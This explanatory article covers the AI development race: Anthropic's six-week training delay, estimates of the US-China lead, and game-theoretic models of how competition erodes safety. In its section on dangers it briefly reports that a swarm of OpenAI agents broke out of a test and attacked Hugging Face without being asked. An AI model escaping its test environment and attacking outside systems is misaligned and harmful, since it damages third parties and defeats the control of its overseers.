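# Coordination problems in AI development: whether a competitive race can be restrained

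## What the coordination problem is

A coordination problem in AI development arises when companies or governments would all prefer a slower, more careful pace, but each keeps speeding up because it expects that slowing down alone would give a rival the lead. The result is usually called a race, in which each party hurries or cuts precautions for fear of being overtaken.

Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, faced this problem publicly on November 30, 2026, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic would use the time to tighten security and improve alignment, the work of making AI systems act in line with human values and intentions. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei called six weeks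 "substantial", since American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A rival three months behind would halve the gap if it kept working during the delay.

The delay was unilateral restraint because it did not depend on any rival doing the same. Anthropic knew that such restraint could set it back against competitors. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a skeptical blog post, quotes the company's October share prospectus, which warns that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". The post also points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one, so a competitor willing to match the delay would have to trust Anthropic that it was real.

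Amodei (2026) had set out the policy behind the delay two months earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called it "pacing", which means slowing work on AI capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. A pause stops a defined activity, such as training or releasing a model, for a time. A moratorium is a pause that binds every party able to carry on the activity. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had delayed training its own most powerful models in September, and that both OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage.

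The companies want the time because of two dangers. One is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, though nobody had asked them to. The other is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, with less and less human work. Amodei believes this has begun across the industry. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers believed that help from AI itself was much of the reason, WPXI reports. If that continues, a company will make more progress in each month of lead than in the one before, and will lose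 more by giving a month away.

### The parties and the distance between them

A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the most capable level yet reached. Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI as the top four in the United States. Gul's *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (2026) counts only three leading American companies, compared with a changing group of dozens in China. The Chinese companies include the technology giants Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and startups such as DeepSeek and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai). Most of them publish their best models as open weights, files that anyone can download and run, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. The same article reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what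 OpenAI and Anthropic earn.

The race also involves governments, chiefly those of the United States and China. The US government restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and its AI plan is titled "Winning the Race". The Chinese government stresses a shared duty to keep AI under human control, while Chinese companies work to catch up. Other countries play smaller parts. France has its own developer, Mistral AI, which is well behind the leaders, and Chinese companies rent computing power in third countries. The public in all these countries, and in countries with no AI industry, will live with whatever the developers build.

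Estimates of how close the race is depend on the source and the measure. On November 30, Amodei put the gap between American companies at a few months and their lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to twelve months. He is hardly neutral, since his company, Anthropic, argues in *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* that democracies must lead in AI. Epoch AI, a research organization, provides an independent estimate through its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. Since 2023, every model at the top of that index has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen. That average is near the bottom of Amodei's six-to-twelve-month range.

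Epoch's scores also allow a rough comparison of the American companies. In late 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152.0 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 149.9. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year in Epoch AI's trend data, so the four-point gap between first and third equals about three and a half months of progress. However, the uncertainty ranges overlap, so even the order of the three is uncertain, and the scores are now a year old.

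For 2026 the estimates scatter more:

- Epoch AI finds that since January the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average.
- On cybersecurity skills alone the lag is six to seven months, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 the strongest open-weight model, according to Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.
- Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the Chinese lag at up to nine months, under pressure from export controls and an American crackdown on copying.

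Estimates of the lag differ partly because of how it is measured. Epoch's four-month lag corresponds to 8 points on its index, but at 14 points a year, 8 points would be nearly seven months. Capabilities rise in jumps as companies release new models, so the lag depends on whether one compares the trailing model with the next frontier model above it, the next one below it, or a smooth line through them all, as scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*.

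The top American and Chinese models score within a few percent of each other on some measures, but even a small difference in score can amount to months of progress. Stanford's AI Index found a gap of 2.7 percent, Caixin Global (2026) reported in April, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave around 3 percent in October. On Epoch's index in late 2025, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored less than 6 percent below Gemini 3 Pro, which was equivalent to over seven months of progress at the usual rate. Six to nine months seems a fair working estimate of the American lead in late 2026. The true lead may be longer, because American companies often use their best models internally for months before release. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months for that.

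Compute, the chips and computing power used to train and run AI models, explains much of the American lead. The leading American companies have roughly 16 times as much of it as the leading Chinese ones. ChinaTalk cites an estimate that this advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months, and that Chinese developers recover half of that lead by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. The evidence for the distillation claim is thin. If it is right, the follower's speed depends partly on the leader's, because a leader that slows down leaves its pursuers less to copy.

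These numbers don't establish how large a lead would make slowing down acceptable. Qian asked people in Washington that question for *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* and found that nobody had a clear answer. She argues that perceived threat drives the decision more than benchmarks do. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, took a lead of six to nine months as proof that "every month counts".

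### One table, two games

Economists call this a collective action problem, in which each party's best choice for itself leaves all of them worse off than a joint choice would. Whether trust alone could solve it depends on the payoffs. Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose once between restraint and racing, without seeing the other's choice. Each cell lists A's payoff first. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

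| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 (with shared risk: 0, 2) |
| **A races** | 4, 0 (with shared risk: 2, 0) | 1, 1 |

Two parties, A and B, each choose whether to restrain or race. If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by restraining and 1 by racing. A therefore gets one point more by racing whatever B does, and B faces the same choice. Both race and get 1 each, although both would get 3 if they restrained. In this game, known as the prisoner's dilemma, joint racing is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. Joint restraint is not an equilibrium, because either side can gain a point by defection, that is, by breaking the restraint to get ahead. Promises do not help, because an agreement would have to change the payoffs, for instance with a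 penalty of more than one point for whoever breaks it.

Now suppose that a developer that cuts its precautions and races alone may cause a catastrophe that ruins its own prize too. If catastrophe counts as 0 and has an even chance of happening, the lone racer's payoff falls from 4 to 2. The payoff for a joint race stays at 1, assuming it already includes the danger. Against a restrained rival, A now gets 3 by restraining and 2 by racing, so joint restraint is stable. Joint racing is also stable, because restraint against a racing rival still yields 0. Game theorists call this an assurance game or a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can bring down a stag together but are each tempted to chase a hare.

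What A should do now depends on what it expects of B. Let *p* be the probability, in A's estimate, that B will restrain itself:

- Restraint is worth 3*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 3*p*.
- Racing is worth 2*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*.

Restraint is the better choice when 3*p* > 1 + *p*, which means when *p*, the confidence that the other side will also show restraint, is above one half. At 60 percent confidence, restraint is worth 1.8 and racing 1.6, while at 40 percent restraint is worth 1.2 and racing 1.4. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is worth 1 + 3*p*, always one point more than restraint, so racing is the better choice at any level of confidence.

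Martin writes that the companies see their position as "a kind of prisoner's dilemma", in which neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage. Strictly, that describes a stag hunt, because in a prisoner's dilemma a company that was assured its rival would slow down would still do better by racing.

The game the parties are in depends largely on how dangerous they believe racing is. With these payoffs, the value of racing alone drops below 3 once the chance of catastrophe exceeds one in four. A developer that puts the risk at 5 percent is still in the prisoner's dilemma and will race. A more worried rival that knows this has no reason to restrain itself either, so disagreement about the danger can be enough to cause a race.

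The threshold of one half is just as sensitive to the other cells. A catastrophe caused by B would also hit a restrained A. If that lowers A's payoff from 0 to −1, A needs to be two-thirds sure that B will restrain itself before doing the same. Anything that raises this payoff lowers the threshold. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, claims that responsible practices attract recruits and customers, and that rivals then copy them. If this, or the follower's dependence on the leader, raises the payoff from 0 to 0.5, A needs to be only one-third sure.

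More players make trust harder. Suppose that a single defector spoils restraint for everyone, and that each rival independently has an 80 percent chance of holding back. The chance that all of them hold back is 51 percent with three rivals and 11 percent with ten. A deal that must also hold for dozens of Chinese developers is therefore harder to trust than one among a handful of American companies.

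### Companies, states and publics

Customers and investors create the competitive pressure between companies. A company that delays a release, spends heavily on safety or withholds a powerful capability may give its competitors an advantage, as The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable AI systems* explains. A government can act as an outside authority and impose the same limit on every developer under its laws, so that obeying doesn't put any of them behind a domestic rival. Amodei wants companies in democratic countries to coordinate their pace, but concedes that some forms of this are legally difficult without government support.

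States have no such authority above them. The Indian Express describes each country as reluctant to restrain its own companies because of the other country, so the race between states blocks the obvious solution to the race between companies. In Amodei's account, democracies can slow down only by about as much as they are ahead of China. Whether that is enough depends on how long safety work will take. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown, far more than the lead allows, and therefore probably a deal with China. ChinaTalk is more hopeful that the United States could regulate on its own, without necessarily needing a deal.

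Unlike rival developers, the public is not a player in the game shown in the table, though it bears the risk. A developer weighs its own gains against its own share of a catastrophe, and most of the loss would fall on other people. Even companies that trusted each other completely could therefore agree on a pace that most people would find reckless. They could also agree on one that is too slow, and delay harms people too. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Martin cites a projection that AI investment could reach 2.5 percent of American GDP in 2027, so a sharp slowdown would also hurt people who own no AI shares. Amodei writes that society "must have a say" in how the technology is used, but a pact between developers, or between Washington and Beijing, would not by itself give the public that say.

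## The argument for joint restraint and the objections to it

People who favor joint restraint argue that each developer will take too much risk if left to itself. Their argument has five steps:

1. Safety work costs a developer time.
2. Being first brings a large advantage.
3. A disaster would harm everyone, so no developer bears its full cost.
4. Each developer therefore takes more risk than all of them would choose together.
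5. Only joint action, through an agreement or a common rule, brings the risk down.

An invented example shows how the fourth step follows. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion could test its next model for another month and cut the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by one percentage point. On average, the extra testing would save the world $100 billion. It would save the developer at most $10 billion, because the developer can't lose more than it is worth. If its rivals keep working and the delay would cost it $20 billion in lost business, it will skip the tests. If every rival waits too, the delay might cost each of them only $5 billion, and all of them would rather wait.

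But suppose the joint delay cost each of the four companies $15 billion. They would then agree to skip the tests, even though waiting would cost them $60 billion in total and the world would save $100 billion.

### Whether safety slows a developer down

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, worked through most of this argument. They call development responsible when most people would tolerate the risk of harm and the evidence for that risk estimate is good enough. This requires testing, careful data selection, research into social effects and a willingness to delay or abandon a system. The same money and staff could have produced a less constrained system sooner. Some of the cost is permanent, as when a company refuses to build a lucrative facial recognition system because it might undermine civil liberties.

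In many markets, buyers can see how safe a product is and pay less for a dangerous one, which gives the maker a reason to fix it. Askell and colleagues argue that buyers of AI mostly can't see this, and that even the engineers who build neural networks struggle to predict how they will fail. Accidents could expose the bad products, but some accidents can't be undone. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites the Boeing 737 Max as a warning. Under pressure to catch up with Airbus, Boeing hid the aircraft's limitations, and people died. This happened even though airlines are expert buyers and aviation is heavily regulated.

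The first premise is therefore true of only some safety work. A model that ignores instructions is a bad product, so developers have a commercial reason to fix it. But customers would notice little difference after months of tests for rare, catastrophic behavior, and those tests do slow a developer down. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, seems to agree. Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, quotes him as believing that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

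### How much being first is worth

A company that gets to market first can patent its inventions or keep them secret, make it hard for customers to leave, and secure scarce chips, data and researchers. A company that comes later can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. Askell and colleagues cite studies in which latecomers often do better, and concede that the same may be true of AI. They say their paper analyzes pessimistic scenarios, in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage. Even without a finish line, companies that only want to stay ahead of each other feel the same pressure when the gap between them is small.

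In a race between states to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), the supposed prize is a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate the world. AGI is AI at least as capable as the most competent people in every kind of intellectual work. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that the winner would gain this advantage, mainly because domination may require a very wide gap in AI capability. If capability came in numbered levels, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29.

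Such a gap would be hard to open and keep. Followers can distill the leader's models or steal them. Stopping a determined state from stealing them requires level 4 or 5 on a five-level security scale, and AI companies are generally thought to be at 2 or 3. A state that expected to be subjugated might also sabotage the leader's data centers. A burst of recursive self-improvement could widen the gap quickly, but it would also make it more likely that nobody controls the result.

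Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that none of this is conclusive. An American lead of only six to nine months is consistent with their argument. METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as a year ago is less consistent with it, unless the followers are speeding up too.

### Who pays for a disaster

Drug companies also gain from reaching the market first, yet they don't compete by cutting safety to nothing. Askell and colleagues think the likeliest reason is that regulators, courts and customers already make them pay for much of the harm they do. They doubt that the same pressures are strong enough in AI:

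- Much of the harm falls on people who never bought the product, and some of it on future generations, who can't sue.
- Some harms, such as a loss of trust in what people read online, can't be traced to any one company.
- A large enough disaster would cost more than the company or its insurer could pay.
- Regulators may not understand the systems well enough to set the right standard, and companies can move to a laxer country.
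- If progress is sudden, a court case comes too late.

Fear for their own survival might restrain developers where the courts can't. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two firms that both lose all future profits if disaster strikes, and find that self-interest alone can support restraint if the danger is high enough. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, make a similar case for states. But a developer that doubts the danger will still race, and even one that believes in it will count only its own loss, which was a tenth of the total in the invented example.

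The third premise is most plausible for very large disasters. The word "only" in the fifth premise is too strong, because a single government could narrow the gap with strict liability or mandatory tests, without any agreement among rivals, at least for the developers under its laws.

### What makes cooperation likelier

Competition makes all these incentives weaker. If one company cuts its safety work to move faster, its rivals fall back in the ranking and have a reason to cut theirs. Askell and colleagues think this could continue until winning is barely worth the risk. They also set out what would stop it. Let *a* be a company's payoff when both sides restrain themselves, *b* when it restrains itself alone, *c* when it races alone and *d* when both race. If *p* is the chance that the other side restrains itself, restraint pays when

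*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

Each of the five symbols corresponds to one factor that favors cooperation. The last column of the table changes one number at a time from the stag hunt described earlier (*a* = 3, *b* = 0, *c* = 2, *d* = 1). In that game, a developer had to be more than 50 percent confident that its rival would cooperate for cooperation to be the better choice.

| Factor | What changes | What could change it | Confidence needed |
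|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | *p* rises | Openness about plans and conduct | Still 50%, but easier to reach |
| Shared upside | *a* rises from 3 to 4 | Customers pay more for safe systems | 33% |
| Low exposure | *b* rises from 0 to 0.5 | Customers stay with a careful company that falls behind | 33% |
| Low advantage | *c* falls from 2 to 1 | Fines or liability for cutting corners | 33% |
| Shared downside | *d* falls from 1 to 0.5 | Evidence that a joint race is more dangerous than it seemed | 33% |

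Trust and payoffs affect each other. If a company sees that its rival would gain less from cheating, it will trust that rival more. Companies tend to return trust they can see, though distrust spreads in the same way. Repeated dealings make cooperation easier, because a company that cheats can expect retaliation later. Cooperation is harder in a close race, where a small cut in safety may be enough to take the lead.

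Askell and colleagues recommend four strategies: correcting false beliefs about the risks and about rivals' intentions, working together on shared research problems, opening more of AI development to oversight, and rewarding companies that meet safety standards. They admit that their model is crude, because real companies cooperate to varying degrees, may cut corners without meaning to, and may disagree about whether anyone has broken an agreement.

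### Should a careful leader race?

An influential answer comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote his 2024 prediction that superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all intellectual work, will bring "a decisive economic and military advantage" and put the free world's survival at stake. If he is right, a careful developer that gives up its lead lets a less careful one decide how much safety is enough. A lead also lets the careful developer take precautions without falling behind.

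Supporters of racing add that slowing down may not help safety much. Alignment researchers need powerful models to study, and those models may soon do much of the research themselves.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one arrives. Tests for dangerous behavior are also of little use if competition keeps a developer from stopping when a model fails them. And some dangers, such as a war to prevent a rival from winning, require laws and agreements, which better models can't speed up by much.

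They then use payoffs to try to show that racing isn't even in a country's own interest. They start from a prisoner's dilemma and lower the payoff of a joint race to 1, because such a race is dangerous. They also lower the payoff of racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner may not get a decisive advantage. Racing and restraint then have the same payoff of 3 against a restrained rival. From this they conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But against a rival that races, the payoff is still 1 for racing and 0 for restraint, so the slightest doubt that the rival will show restraint makes racing the better choice.

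Their case therefore also depends on the claim that restraint by one side makes the other less likely to race. With their payoffs, this effect has to be large. If a rival would hold back 20 percent of the time when its opponent races, it must hold back more than 47 percent of the time when its opponent does. They give good reasons to expect some effect but do not measure its size.

How rivals respond and how large an advantage the winner gains are questions of fact, but how bad it would be for the other side to win is partly a question of values. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that the "single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance". Someone who considers that outcome less bad than human extinction can accept all of his factual claims and still want to slow down.

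### What delay costs

Andreessen called the same essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. If AI is going to cure diseases and make people richer, every month of delay harms the people it would have helped. The economist Tyler Cowen also doubts that a pause would teach anyone much. An article from the think tank CIRSD quotes him asking what a six-month halt to social media in 2006 would have achieved, given that people still argue about its effects. This is a good objection to a pause for reflection, but a weaker one to a delay for security work and model tests, which engineers can do before release. Effects on jobs or politics, like those of social media, may only show up once people use the technology.

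The size of the loss depends on how much growth AI will bring. Amodei has predicted that American growth will rise from 2 percent a year to between 10 and 15 percent. *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026), by an Oxford author in The Korea Times, calls such hopes an illusion. It argues that manufacturing and professions such as law and banking make up about 20 percent of the economy, so doubling their productivity would bring a one-time gain of only 20 percent in total output. *AI与我们的经济未来* (Jones 2026), a translation of an article for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, argues that the slowest tasks hold back the rest of the economy, so growth might pass 5 percent a year, but only over decades. Jones joined Anthropic in June, after finishing the article.

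These forecasts allow a crude estimate of the output lost to delay. If AI raises growth from 2 to 5 percent, a one-year delay leaves output about 3 percent lower in every later year. With Amodei's numbers, the loss is 7 to 11 percent. If Anthropic's six weeks delayed the whole economy's gains by as much, output would be about a third of 1 percent lower at Jones's rate. At that rate, a year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of a disaster that destroys everything by about three percentage points. The main factual question is whether a delay would reduce the risk by that much, and nobody knows the answer.

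The estimate leaves out people who would die waiting for a cure. How much those deaths count against a small reduction in risk depends on how much weight future generations get, and better growth forecasts won't settle that question. People who care mostly about those alive today will weigh the deaths heavily, while people who give future generations full weight will care far more about extinction, because it would prevent all of those future lives.

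Two further economic arguments against restraint are weaker. The first is that a slowdown would wreck the economy. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, replies that the resources now going into AI would go to other uses. The second comes from Cowen, who has challenged people worried about AI to turn their fears into investment advice. Yglesias answers that the advice he got from them was mostly optimistic, such as buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, and that it made money. People can consistently expect AI to be both profitable and dangerous, and nobody could collect on a bet that humans will go extinct.

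### Whom restraint protects

Fudenberg and Koh name the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz among critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of established companies. The podcast episode *Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026) covers what happens if a handful of labs come to dominate AI. Horowitz considers open-source models critical for security, innovation and competition. His venture capital firm invests in AI startups, so he has an interest in the outcome too.

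The timing of the companies' appeals has fed the suspicion. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic made its call in June, days after it reportedly filed to sell shares at a valuation near $1 trillion. Fortune (2026) reported that in July Amodei and senior scientists at OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind signed a statement asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI down. According to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026), critics complained that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that the industry could stop itself.

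A company can sincerely want a rule for everyone and still be unwilling to stop alone. The suspicion that companies support rules to protect their profits is harder to dismiss, because some rules would do that. A limit on only the most capable models would hold back the leaders and let others catch up, but licenses, mandatory audits and a ban on open weights would burden a startup more than a company worth $1 trillion. The rules that companies lobby for would therefore be better evidence of their motives than the timing of their statements.

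Askell and colleagues note that companies can agree on a minimum level of safety and still compete on everything else. Pacing fits that description less easily, because it restrains capability work, which is what the companies compete on. Even once the effects of a rule are known, how much competition is worth giving up for safety is a question of values.

### Chips that pile up during a pause

A ban on training larger models wouldn't stop factories from making chips or researchers from finding ways to train with less computing power. Suppose these advances together quadruple the effective computing power available for training each year. After a two-year pause, the first new model could be trained with 16 times as much effective computing power as the last one. People would then face one large jump instead of several smaller steps that they could have studied and adapted to.

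Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, see a related problem with a halt that states enforce by threatening to sabotage each other's large data centers. Hardware and algorithms would keep improving until developers could pass the old frontier without a large data center, so the halt would become harder to police the longer it lasted.

The objection has partial answers. Developers that can't train larger models may order fewer chips, though they would still want many to run their existing models. A limit that rises slowly, which is the aim of pacing, leaves less of a backlog than a full stop. The jump is also less dangerous if safety researchers have used the time well. Fudenberg and Koh's model can't test the objection, because its firms resume after a pause at the capability they had before, with the same top speed. In the model, stopping late has another drawback, because systems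 already ahead of safety work remain dangerous during the pause until that work catches up.

This dispute is almost entirely about facts, and the length of the pause matters most. Little would accumulate in six weeks, but a moratorium of several years would also need limits on chips.

### The danger of a strong enforcer

The Internet Governance Project (2026), a group that studies internet policy, argues that a worldwide pause can't work because no one could force a large, unwilling state to obey. It adds that an effective pause would require systematic surveillance and control of computing worldwide, which would make the enforcer itself a threat.

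Anthropic wants something narrower. *The architecture of a pause* (Sloan, 2026) quotes the company's hope for systems that would let developers verify that others "have actually stopped or slowed". That might mean monitoring a few large data centers rather than everyone's computers. But if training a frontier model becomes cheaper, inspectors will have to monitor more places, so the accumulation of hardware strengthens this objection too. For enforcement, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest severe economic sanctions, which rival states could impose without a world authority.

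They also point out that a race can end in a concentration of power, since whoever wins a decisive advantage could use it to dominate everyone else. A body that the United States and China ran together would at least have two rivals watching each other. There is little direct evidence on whether it would stay within its limits. People who fear permanent tyranny more than a loss of control may reasonably refuse to build such a body, even if they accept every premise of the argument for restraint.

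## Models in which competition erodes safety

Askell and colleagues argued that competition will lead rivals to reduce each other's safety work. Formal models use equations to show how much a race could reduce safety, and under what conditions. Nobody has fitted these models to data from real AI companies, so their percentages are illustrations rather than forecasts.

### A race between skill and recklessness

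Most later models build on Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, a report from Oxford University that the journal *AI & Society* published in 2016. Their race has six rules:

- There are *n* teams, and the first to build a powerful AI wins.
- Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and *µ*, with every value equally likely.
- Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
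- A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins.
- The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works.

The last rule defines enmity, *e*. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number *µ* sets how much skill matters. Dropping every precaution adds at most 1 to a team's score, so skipping precautions largely determines who wins when *µ* is 0.1 but has little effect when *µ* is 10.

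Armstrong and colleagues solve the race for three levels of knowledge. In the first, no team knows any capability, even its own. They thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when people knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. All teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Suppose one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*:

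- Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *s*, and letting a rival win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the difference is *se* and the expected gain is *εse*/*µ*.
- In the 1/*n* of cases in which it would have won anyway, its AI is now more dangerous. The expected loss is *ε*/*n*.

The gain and the loss are equal when the safety level *s* is *µ*/(*en*), where *n* is the number of teams. The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero if *µ* is at least *en*. With two teams, *µ* = 1.5 and *e* = 1, safety is 0.75, the risk is 25 percent, and each team's average payoff is 0.375. If both teams took full precautions, each would get 0.5, but either could then do better by cutting its own precautions a little.

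In the second case each team knows its own capability, *x*, but not its rivals'. Balancing gain and loss in the same way gives *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to the maximum of 1. Weak teams take the most risk because they seldom win, and so seldom suffer for being unsafe. With *T* = *en* − *e* + 1, the risk is 1 − *nµ*/((*n* + 1)*T*) when *µ* is below *T*, and *T*ⁿ/((*n* + 1)*µ*ⁿ) otherwise.

In the third case, every team knows every team's capability. Let Δ be the gap between the top two. To overtake the leader, the second team must set its safety just below *s* − Δ, which is then its chance of success and so its expected utility. If it stays behind, its expected utility is (1 − *e*)*s*. The leader chooses the highest safety level at which the second team gains nothing by overtaking, which is *s* = Δ/*e*, capped at 1 as before. Averaged over all possible gaps, the risk is 1 − *µ*/(*e*(*n*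 + 1)) when *µ* is below *e*. When *µ* is larger, the risk exceeds that expression by (*µ* − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)*µ*ⁿ).

With *µ* = 1.5, these formulas give the following risks of disaster:

| Race | No information | Own capability only | All capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

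In every row, the race is safest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. When each team knows only its own capability, the stronger ones give up part of their advantage for more safety. With two teams and *e* = 1, this halves the range of scores, so the same cut in safety is twice as likely to change who wins. When teams know everyone's capability, a leader far ahead can be careful, but a leader with a rival close behind has to drop nearly all its precautions.

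Whether it is more dangerous for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on the model's parameters. In the private case, a winner is dangerous only if it is weak, which means every team is weak, whereas in the public case the top two teams only have to be close in capability. As skill matters more, the chance that every team is weak falls much faster than the chance that the top two are close. With two teams, *e* = 1 and *µ* = 4, the risk is 8 percent in the private case and 23 percent in the public one. At *µ* = 8, the risks are 2 and 12 percent. Lower enmity can make the private case riskier, as the last row of the table shows, so the report's summary that danger increases the more teams know is too sweeping.

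Extra teams usually add risk too, but they can reduce it when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, because a larger field makes a weak winner less likely. At *µ* = 6 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 2.1 to 0.5 percent. Armstrong and colleagues still think merging teams would usually help, as would joint projects and other ways of reducing enmity. They also warn that keeping capabilities secret could destroy the trust teams need to reach an agreement.

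### When luck also decides the winner

In that model the highest score always wins, though real research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of the rules for a race between two states but made the outcome uncertain. A state whose score is ahead by *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*md*)), where *m* is what they call the decisiveness of the race. If two states are tied and one cuts its safety by 0.1, its chance of winning rises from 50 percent to 55 percent when *m* is 2, to 65 percent when *m* is 6 and to 88 percent when *m* is 20.

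Cutting corners therefore gains little in an uncertain race, even against a close rival. Weak states also have less reason to gamble when capabilities are public, because they can see that they can't win. In a simulation with *µ* = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that open knowledge of capabilities was safer than private knowledge when *m* was below about 6, and more dangerous above it. Knowing nothing was still at least as safe as private knowledge.

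They illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet Union boasted of an arsenal it didn't have, and the US Air Force believed it was far behind. By 1961, when the Americans discovered the mistake, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviets had 4. The example is only loosely relevant, because it shows how many weapons a frightened state built rather than how carelessly it built them.

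It is hard to tell how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when developers are refining an established technology, and the steady rise in AI capability scores fits that description. But in late 2025 the top three American companies were too close to rank, and none had won anything final by being slightly ahead, which suggests low decisiveness. Until someone measures decisiveness, the model can't show whether companies should publish what their systems can do. The model concerns information about capability, so it gives companies no reason to hide their safety practices.

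In *Information in risky technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager point out that leading AI labs publish their capabilities and still invest heavily in safety, which the original model wouldn't predict for close rivals. They also warn against trusting any single model too much, including their own.

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models states that can wait and learn before they deploy a technology. A state that is behind usually waits to deploy until it catches up. But if it is capable and hostile enough, it may risk deploying an unsafe version while still behind, in which case the danger decreases once it catches up. A larger American lead over China could therefore make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on how hostile the two countries are to each other.

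### Safety advances spent on speed

Better safety research may not make AI safer, even if it makes precautions cost less. Robert Trager, Paolo Bova and three co-authors identified this problem in a 2022 working paper. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* illustrates it with a hypothetical case. Researchers discover a cheap way to align many AI systems and share it with everyone, but years later the systems that companies deploy may be just as risky as before.

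Competition can cancel the benefit of a safety breakthrough through risk compensation, which means taking more risk because an activity has become safer. For example, a company might accept a 10 percent risk of disaster from its best model. If a breakthrough halves the risk at every level of performance, the company can keep the same model at 5 percent, or build a more powerful one and return to 10 percent. If its rivals build the more powerful model, the company has a strong reason to do the same.

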